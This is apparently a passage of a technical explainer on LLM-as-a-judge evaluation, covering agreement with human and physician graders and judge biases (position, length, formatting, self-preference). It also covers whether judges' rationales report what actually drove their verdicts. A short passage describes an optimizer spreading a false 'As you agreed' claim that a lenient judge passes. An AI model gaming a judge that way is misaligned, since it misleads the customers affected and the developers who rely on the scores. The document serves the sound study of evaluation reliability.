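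Norman and colleagues report that judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, although Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places in their full ranking, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The order changes partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that tiny differences affect it. The benchmarks also test different abilities. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are nearly equal on MT-Bench, at 0.45 and 0.46, but score 0.31 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. A judge can therefore match people's preferences between chatbot answers and still be poor at spotting wrong answers. In the shop's rubric, checking statements about the refund policy is closer to JudgeBench, while judging whether the agent acknowledged the inconvenience is closer to MT-Bench.

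The last two columns show repeat reliability and position bias. Repeat reliability is 1 when a judge always returns the same verdicts, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 1 even though its verdicts would be useless. Position bias is the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, after the judge has seen each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, but one of the two positions won about 69% of its comparisons. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

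Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of the answers, repeating each judgment at least three times and testing on both preferences and correctness. They also found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), but they used only one pairwise prompt. They switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the same judges might perform differently with reasoning on.

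### Human agreement as a ceiling

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can score on these tests. Suppose two reviewers each grade 90% of support runs correctly and make independent mistakes. They would then agree with each other on 82% of runs, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. The 82% is a fair target for a judge that replaces one reviewer, but a very good judge can exceed it.

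*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with human graders. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a supplied correct answer, and the judges did the same. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.80.

The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. A judge can pass this test even if it marks every answer too low by the same amount, so the second test compared each judge's average agreement with the three human graders (measured by kappa) to the graders' agreement with one another. Of the 36 judges, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and four were more than one standard deviation above it. The other nine failed, including GPT-4o with a kappa of 0.73 and GPT-5-chat with 0.72.

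Han and colleagues suggest that the four "super-consistent" judges may be more reliable than individual people, or may ignore subtleties on which people reasonably differ. We can't tell which from these results, because the four kappas, 0.804 to 0.813, are barely above the human 0.801, and the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. Each judge's score was also an average of two calls, which reduces random error in the judge's scores but not in the human ones.

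### Averaged labels and contested items

Judges do worse on more subjective qualities. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed three software engineering benchmarks. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (short notes describing a change to a program), and nine had rated the readability of each of 124 code snippets.

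Studies often measure how well a judge agrees with the median human rating, then compare that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favors the judge, because a median cancels some of the raters' quirks. If three people rate the tone of a reply 3, 4 and 5, a judge that returns 4 matches the median exactly, while no two people agree.

To compare GPT-4 with people more fairly, He and colleagues held out each person in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but treats a difference of three points as worse than a difference of one. On how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, held-out people scored 0.78 against the median and GPT-4 scored 0.75. GPT-4 appears better than people only if its score is compared with the 0.69 agreement among individual people.

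The best judge from each original study scored below the matched human reference in all nine benchmark comparisons, which cover different qualities and programming languages. The gap was largest for the fluency of Java code summaries, where the judge scored 0.22 and people scored 0.52. On readability, the judge scored 0.28 and people scored 0.40, but this difference was not statistically significant.

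*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, makes a similar mismatched comparison. The average of three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people, which the paper describes as at least as high as the 0.71 correlation between individual people. But if individuals correlate at 0.71, the averages of two separate three-person panels should correlate at about 0.88 by the Spearman–Brown formula, which is higher than the judges' 0.78.

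Overall agreement also hides how much people disagree on particular items. On half of the commit messages, the six ratings of how well the message explained the reason differed by at least two points on a scale of 0 to 4. When He and colleagues looked only at contested items, judges sometimes seemed better than people. On code summaries that received three different ratings for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among people was about zero.

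A control experiment using only human ratings shows why GPT-4-turbo's lead over human raters is misleading. He and colleagues treated one person as the judge and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. This person also seemed better than the other two, by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Selecting summaries on which two raters disagree makes almost any third rater seem better than them.

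The judge, GPT-4-turbo, also made mistakes where the human graders agreed with each other. On summaries that all three people rated the same for content, its agreement with them was only 0.63 to 0.68.

Newer judges were not consistently better than the older one. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several judge calls. Each beat the older judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. The three newer models used the original studies' prompts, so they might do better with prompts designed for them. Although the combined systems ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, they scored 0.52 and 0.46 on readability. Both scores were above the human reference of 0.40, but the differences were not statistically significant.

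He and colleagues also propose a single score, human-ceiling agreement, that gives less weight to contested items. For each item, let D be the average distance between the judge's rating and the human ratings, C the average distance between people, and R the expected distance between a random rating and the human ones. The weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative:

human-ceiling agreement = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

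A judge scores 0 if it rates at random and 1 if its ratings are as close to people's as people's ratings are to each other. A score above 1 would mean only that the judge's ratings are closer to people's than people's are to each other. With this scoring, the most contested half of the commit messages carries only 17% of the weight in the score for explaining the reason. He et al. recommend leaving contested items to human reviewers.

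### Physicians and HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 medical scenarios, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers using criteria based on medical knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalyzed the data behind this check. It contains 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The usual measure for these data, macro F1, is the average of two scores, one for "met" and one for "not met":

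F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses)

Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so averaging the scores for "met" and "not met" keeps the more common verdict from dominating the result. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against physicians, while physicians' scores against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across medical themes.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Almost every case had two graders, so any verdict on a disputed case contradicts one of them. Even the best possible grader could therefore match only about 89% of the individual labels. Treating one label per case as correct would hide this limit and count agreement with the other physician as an error.

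Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, but on 13% of cases without these problems, even when the medical question itself was uncertain. Clearer questions and fuller records might therefore reduce disagreement, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

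A grader that matches physicians can still produce final scores that differ from published ones. *MeditronFO (2026)* tested another grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the same labels, and it scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians. But it gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model a score 6.4 points below OpenAI's published score on HealthBench Consensus, a subset of the benchmark. On the full benchmark, it gave the model a higher score at low reasoning effort than OpenAI did at high effort.

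Agreement with humans can also vary widely between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The shop would need a separate check for each of its four criteria.

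HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, focuses on questions from clinicians. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric, and its scoring method adjusts for answer length. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the original HealthBench, includes a new grader check in which two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. On 52 cases that also had labels from the original physicians, English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between those physicians.

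### Shared errors and optimized scores

All these comparisons can miss mistakes that people share. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional against medical guidelines and found that 28 contradicted them and 67 had no support in them. If physicians and a judge both apply a mistaken criterion as written, they agree perfectly.

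Agreement can also rise because the judge persuades people. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have caught real mistakes or argued convincingly for wrong answers, and counting votes can't show which.

Style can influence both people and model judges. Zheng and colleagues reported that training a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Some of the MT-Bench gain may reflect better instruction-following, but they noted that such training can quickly teach a model a style that matches GPT-4's preferences and, approximately, people's.

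Agreement on a fixed sample also doesn't show what will happen once an optimizer selects for the judge's approval. Suppose 2 of 200 labeled support runs contain the false claim "As you agreed", and the judge passes both. These mistakes lower its agreement with human graders by only one percentage point, but an optimizer can make the phrase appear in every run.

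## Experiments that alter the input to see whether the score moves

Grading the same support run with and without the phrase "As you agreed" would show whether the phrase affects the judge. Many experiments on judges follow this design. Some change a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, their length or layout, the wording of the judge's prompt or the identity of the author, so the verdict should stay the same. Others plant an error, which should lower the score. A useful judge has to pass both tests, because one that approved every run would have perfectly stable verdicts but miss every planted error.

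Testing whether an irrelevant change to the input alters a judge's verdict requires no human labels. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) presented pairs of news summaries to judges in both orders. If a judge's verdict changes with the order, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but the test can't show which.

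### Repeated requests and reworded prompts

Even an unchanged request can produce different verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The medians were lower, 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because a minority of questions produced most of the disagreement. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so verdicts should vary less when one answer is clearly better.

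A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. Agreement reached 90% with about 3 repeats and 95% with 11. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 repeats to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. These figures measure only how quickly the judge's majority verdict settles, not whether it is right.

Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) to zero cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in the provider's computing. The order of the answers may also contribute, because it was randomized in each trial, so a judge that always chose the first answer would seem to switch its choice about half the time.

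The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). Yagubyan also reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and reran 10 questions with both models. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. The sample is small and consists of close pairs, whose verdicts change most easily, but the result still supports keeping the judge's prompt fixed when comparing versions of an agent.

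Pointwise scores varied too. A single score on the 10-point scale had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the average scores of the two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the research institute RAND that builds such tests for any judge. One language model rewrites the test items, another checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject them. Dev and colleagues tried it on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

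They used four benchmarks. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model's response is harmful or open to misuse. On PERSUADE, it scores a student essay from 1 to 6. AgentHarm contains transcripts of agents handling harmful requests. The table gives the share of expected verdicts on FORTRESS, HarmBench and PERSUADE, averaged across the four judges.

| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
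|---|---|---|---|
| None (same item repeated) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout only (three variants) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer, same content | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter, same content | 73% | – | 48% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 50% | 63% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges more than paraphrases do. The top row weakens this conclusion. On PERSUADE, judges did about as badly on unchanged essays as on essays with altered spacing, so layout can't explain most of the failures. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than layout changes did. Each benchmark supplied only 10 to 16 items. The bottom row is more worrying for a team looking for failures, because the judges missed half of the reversals on FORTRESS.

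For AgentHarm, the tool edited 16 transcripts so that the agent broke the rubric and 16 so that it met the rubric. People corrected 14 of the 16 planted violations before the test. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each caught 14 of the 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini accepted only 12 of the 16 transcripts that met the rubric, while the other three judges accepted 15 each. Differences of three transcripts are too small to rank the judges.

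Dev and colleagues used Opus instead of Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark because Sonnet's written reasoning often disagreed with its structured score. They saw this in no other model they tested. If this happened in the shop's setup, the program would count one verdict while a developer read an argument for the other. Checking a sample of rationales against the recorded scores would catch the problem.

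### Attractive features in the worse answer

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, which tests 18 judges for 12 biases. Each test starts with two answers, one of which people preferred. For a style bias, a language model adds an attractive feature, such as confident wording, a citation or neat formatting, to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. Another model then discards pairs in which the rewrite changed which answer is better. For other biases, the test swaps the order of the answers or adds a claim that most people prefer the worse one.

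The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong. It ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge. Length, position and formatting strongly affected many of the judges.

This measure overstates the bias of the better judges, because some verdicts would change anyway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right. The net loss was 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504, which lowered its accuracy by about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by 22 points.

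Zhou and colleagues also trained judges on pairs with these misleading features. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of overturned verdicts from 26.9% to 10.8%, while similar training without these pairs reduced it to 20.7%. However, the trained judge was right on 77.4% of the altered pairs, where the worse answer had the misleading feature, but on only 72.1% of the original pairs. This suggests that it learned to mark these features down instead of ignoring them. If so, it could penalize a good answer for being long or well formatted.

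### Identical answers

In a clone test, the judge compares two copies of the same answer, so the only correct verdict is a tie. Zheng and colleagues used this check in 2023, and their judges always passed. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. The title refers to the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

Two Qwen judges compared 102 answers with identical copies, using a neutral prompt and a stricter one that allowed more ties. Neither judge picked a winner in any case under either prompt. In a later run with two other models, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner twice under the neutral prompt. Blank answers can give a misleading result. Llama-3.1-8B chose a winner in all 80 comparisons of empty or whitespace-only answers, but in none of 40 comparisons of identical real text.

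A judge that always declares a tie would pass a clone test without being useful, so Usami and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer was better. With the stricter prompt, Qwen2.5-32B's correct choices fell from 168 to 120 of 204, its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16, and its ties rose from 1 to 67.

Testing a judge with identical answers can also miss position bias. The Llama judge that passed this test then compared 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same checklist. In 58 of the pairs, it chose the same position even after the answers were swapped.

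### Position bias

Differences in test design help explain why published figures on position bias conflict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls the bias negligible in five judges, but measured it on identical answers, where a judge can easily see that a tie is correct. Zarei and colleagues used summaries of similar length and quality and required judges to pick a winner. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

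They suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't find a clear difference in quality. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, judges favored whichever summary was next to the source article. When the article came first, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. When the article came last, it chose the first on 7% and the second on 26%.

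The bias also varies between current models. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5. More accurate judges tend to have less of it. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order reversed 32% of verdicts from their smallest Qwen3 judge, but 12% to 15% of those from MiniMax models.

The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 64% to 68%. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

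Zarei and colleagues tried letting judges answer "equal" and having them analyze the summaries before choosing. When judges gave a separate verdict for each criterion, the two changes together cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The judges still completely reversed their verdicts on 2% to 10% of comparisons, and they named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Offering "equal" without the analysis sometimes increased disagreement.

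Pointwise scoring avoids bias from the order of answers, but not from the order of items in the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering a rubric changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge it tested. Shuffling the rubric spreads the effect across runs but doesn't remove it from any one score.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them is a bias only when the extra words add nothing. In Zarei and colleagues' first comparison, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. They then made the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth of the article's word count. The longer summary still won 57%, although winners were now only about one word longer than losers on average. The drop shows how much length matters, but some of it may reflect facts lost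 in the shorter versions.

Soumik separated the two explanations more directly by expanding answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. The bias was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time.

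Length bias is small in some current tests. Norman and colleagues found a near-zero effect. Yang and colleagues' measure of bias toward padded answers was 0.55 for their smallest judge and about 0.13 for MiniMax models.

Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. With the same content in both answers, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold text. On 30 of these pairs, those four judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

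Teams can remove formatting before grading. Length is harder to control, because an agent may need more words to explain a refund properly, and none of the prompting methods Soumik tried reduced length bias in every model.

### Self-preference

A judge may favor answers from its own model or a related one. One proposed explanation is that the judge gives higher marks to text it can easily predict, which includes its own. Shared mistakes could have the same effect, because a model that has learned a wrong drug dose can write it in an answer and later accept it as a judge.

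A judge may pick its own answers because they are better, so counting how often it does so doesn't measure self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from a similarly capable model. If it votes for its own more often, the excess is self-preference, not just difficulty with the question.

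Recent studies disagree on whether judges favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after accounting for quality, and Zarei and colleagues found none overall in the one judge that also wrote summaries. The effect probably depends on the subject and the models, so a single correction for all judges would be unsafe.

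Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce self-preference, since the judge can still respond to the text itself. In the medical study, self-preference was about 8% weaker when the judges knew which model had written each answer, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it. Using a judge from another company prevents a model from grading its own work, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave like them.

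### Panels of several judges

Using judges from several companies can balance out biases in different directions, but not biases the judges share. On the items that every judge in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* got wrong, 51% of the errors were false verdicts of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items had that label.

In another example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the raw length of its answers, while human ratings correlated at 0.44. Averaging ratings from more judges wouldn't remove this shared reliance on length.

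Dev and colleagues' best panel of three judges was right 90.6% of the time on the AgentHarm transcripts, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. Yang and colleagues found larger changes when judges debated each other. When their weakest judge argued with a stronger one, accuracy rose by about 30 points from the first round to the last. However, their program counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the gain may come from verdicts becoming readable in later rounds.

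### When a bias cancels between two versions

A team comparing two versions of an agent can tolerate some bias in the judge. If the judge adds half a point to every score, the difference between the versions stays correct. Constant error rates in pass-or-fail verdicts shrink the measured difference, as shown earlier, but don't reverse it unless the judge is worse than chance.

The bias stops canceling when the versions differ in the feature that triggers it. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for every ten words in the shop agent's final message. If both versions write 60 words, each gains 0.6 points and the comparison is fair. If the new version writes 110 words, it gains 1.1 points and scores half a point higher even if it handles refunds no better. A switch from plain text to bullet points could have a similar effect. Self-preference is more likely to cancel if both versions run on the same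 model, but it may not cancel if the team moves the agent to the judge's own model.

Position bias favors the new version if the judge always sees it in the preferred position. Randomizing the order removes this advantage, but the bias still makes a real difference look smaller. Suppose the new version would win 70% of comparisons without position bias, but position alone decides half of them. It then wins 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%.

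The shop can test for these effects before accepting a change by taking transcripts from the old agent, rewriting only the final messages to match the new agent's length and format, and grading them again. Any consistent rise in the score comes from the style, because the old agent's actions and the resulting refunds are the same.

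## Experiments on the written rationale

The experiments above cover only the judge's verdicts. A judge also writes a rationale, which teams hope will make the score more accurate, reveal what drove it and help someone fix the agent. A rationale can do one of these without the others. Suppose a judge fails a support run because of the agent's blunt tone but writes that the agent never stated the amount. The rationale gives the wrong cause for the score, but if the amount is missing, the developer can still use it to fix the agent.

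### The order of rationale and score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. A rationale written after the score therefore can't influence it. When the rationale comes first, the score depends on it, and can become more or less accurate depending on whether the rationale's observations are correct. The order may matter less for models that reason privately before they answer.

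*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of calibrating a judge of code quality. The judge rated 54 repositories from 1 to 5. After each round, the calibration loop analyzed where the judge's scores differed from the reference scores and revised the judge's prompt.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
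| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric left agreement at 42.6% to 46.3%, no better than at the start. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and only moved the rationale ahead of the score, which raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. According to Wahi, a judge can ignore advice in a rubric, but it can't write the score first if the format forbids it. The score came first until round 6, which may be why the verification steps in round 4 didn't raise agreement.

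The evidence is weak, however. The number of repositories with exact matches rose only from 23 to 28, and the original prompt had achieved 25. Each round ran once, although Wahi reports that rerunning an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case. Even if round 6 corrected five scores and made no correct score wrong, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

The labels are another weakness, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories and a model calibrated against their scores labeled the other 39. The final prompt matched 80% of the labels on a 15-repository tuning set. If those were the same 15 repositories that the engineers scored, the prompt matched only about 41% of the remaining labels.

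Other studies disagree about whether reasoning first helps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with and without their built-in reasoning on RewardBench. The reasoning judges were about 10 points more accurate and used less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples to the non-reasoning judges' prompts improved accuracy less and increased their computation more than eightfold.

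Zhang, Li and colleagues found the reverse in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which tested two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The judges decided whether medical and scientific answers met rubric criteria, and wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Accuracy was highest in five of eight settings when the verdict came before the critique. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so this result, too, mostly measures agreement between models.

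Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it. That could explain why writing a critique before the verdict does harm, but not why writing one afterward would work better than writing none. A later critique can't change the verdict, so any advantage over giving the verdict alone must come from the prompt's wording, private reasoning or chance. Putting the verdict first also made judges more lenient than putting the critique first. They recognized more of the criteria that answers met but missed more of the failures, so this order is worse for a team looking for failures.

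Reasoning can also remove useful information about close calls. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges often concentrate their probability on one score after reasoning step by step. In the earlier G-Eval example, moving nearly all the probability to 3 would lower the average from 3.5 to about 3 and hide that the answer was close to a 4. Removing the reasoning often improved judging, especially when the researchers used the average score instead of the most likely one.

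Reasoning probably helps most when the judge has to work something out, such as whether a calculation is right, and least when it rates a general impression. A team can test this by swapping the order of the rationale and the score in the output format and regrading runs that people have already labeled.

### Whether the rationale reports the cause

Researchers can test whether rationales mention what drove the verdict by adding an irrelevant label to the prompt, checking that it changes the verdict and searching the rationale for any mention of it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. After each pair, the prompt gave a label for each text, for example dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and left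 the texts unchanged.

The table shows some of the results. "Shift" is how often a judge chose the first text when that text had the favored label, minus how often it chose the first text when the second text had the label, in percentage points. For ethnicity, a positive shift means the judge favored the label "Black".

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
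| GPT-4o | Date | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Author's ethnicity | Factual | 0 | 25% |

Some labels had no influence, so there was no reason for the rationales to mention them. But a shift of 30 points means that swapping the labels reversed the verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. The label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs, which is at least 15% of all verdicts. If the rationales always reported this, at least 15% of them would mention the date, but none of GPT-4o's did. By the same reasoning, at least 37% of Qwen3-235B's rationales on creative texts should have mentioned education, but only 13% did.

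By contrast, Qwen3-235B and Gemma often mentioned the ethnicity label, although it had almost no effect on their choices. A developer who searched rationales for signs of bias would therefore wrongly suspect ethnic bias and miss GPT-4o's preference for recent dates.

The design probably makes judges look less open about what influenced them than they could be. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice first and a brief reason second, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice and left little room to mention minor factors. The models they tested are also old. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier, similar experiment, found no mention of the planted labels.

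A false label can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare a language model's summary with one from older extraction software, first without labels and then with the two source labels swapped. When the verdict stayed the same, they measured how much the explanation changed and whether its wording moved toward the false label. They report substantial effects. Two explanations from the same prompt can also differ by chance, so this measure needs a comparison with repeated runs without labels.

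Tapwal and colleagues propose splitting the judging into steps, which they found made judges much less sensitive to irrelevant labels. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and can't edit the notes afterward. It then scores each criterion from the notes alone and combines the scores into a ranking.

The shop could adapt this to its first criterion by requiring the judge to quote the customer's agreement and give its step number. In a run where the customer never agreed, the judge could quote only the agent's own "As you agreed". A few lines of code could reject any quotation that doesn't come from a customer message sent before the refund.

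### When rationale and score conflict

A rationale can also contradict its score, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's often did in the RAND tests. Zhang and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-OSS-120B whether each critique supported its verdict. Critiques written after the verdict matched it better than critiques written before it in seven of eight settings. This doesn't make them more trustworthy, because a model can write a critique to fit a verdict it has already given. Critiques also matched pass-or-fail verdicts better than scores from 0 to 10 in seven of eight settings. When the smaller judge graded all criteria in one call, its critiques and verdicts matched much less often, which supports the advice to grade one criterion at a time.

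The rationale is sometimes more accurate than the score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with expert graders on students' mathematics, describes two cases in which the judge identified the student's key error but gave too many marks because it didn't apply the rubric's penalty. A program that reads only the score would miss the error the judge found, so disagreements between rationale and score are good candidates for human review.

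A rationale can also agree with its score and be wrong. Wahi describes a service that allocates memory in a busy loop and never releases it, which eventually crashes the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its idiomatic style and conventional names, while the human expert gave it 1. Checking whether the rationale supports the score would not have caught this mistake.

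### Reasons a developer can use

Consider two rationales for the kettle refund in which the agent paid before naming the amount:

```
A. The agent issued the refund in step 6 and first stated the amount
   in step 7. No earlier customer message agrees to a sum. FAIL

B. The agent was polite and professional, resolved the problem
   efficiently and kept the customer well informed. PASS
```

A developer can check the claims in Rationale A in seconds by looking at steps 6 and 7. If they are true, the developer knows to make the agent state the amount and wait for a yes before it calls the refund tool. If they are false, the developer has found a fault in the judge. Rationale B would fit almost any pleasant conversation, so it gives the developer nothing to check or change.

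*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies a similar standard to pairs in which one answer contains a planted error. A rationale counts as correct only if it identifies that error, not if it merely calls the other answer "more accurate" or names a different fault. The shop could test its judge the same way by moving the refund ahead of the customer's agreement in a few good transcripts and counting how many rationales identify the change.

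### Repairs with and without reasons

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) tested whether written feedback leads to better repairs. They rebuilt 129 tasks from real sessions with coding agents, and a judge graded each agent's work on 11 criteria. Other models turned the grades and rationales into repair instructions, which the same agent used to revise its work. In a control condition, the agent started from the same work but received only the original request again.

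Across 19 combinations of model and agent software, scores rose after revision by an average of 10.1 points with the instructions and 4.3 points without them. The gain was larger with the instructions in all 19 combinations, but a second attempt alone accounted for more than 40% of the average improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code gained the most, yet it did worse on 31 of the 129 tasks after revision.

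The remaining 5.8 points may overstate the benefit of the feedback, because the agent's instructions described what the rubric rewarded and the revision was then graded with the same rubric. In a separate calibration on 56 pieces of work, the judge's average kappa with the final human grades was only 0.17, compared with 0.54 for individual people. Some repairs were clearly real, though. In one task, the agent had left a placeholder instead of a user interface, and after the feedback a browser test confirmed that the new pages and forms worked. Shi and colleagues didn't test giving agents scores without reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the scores.

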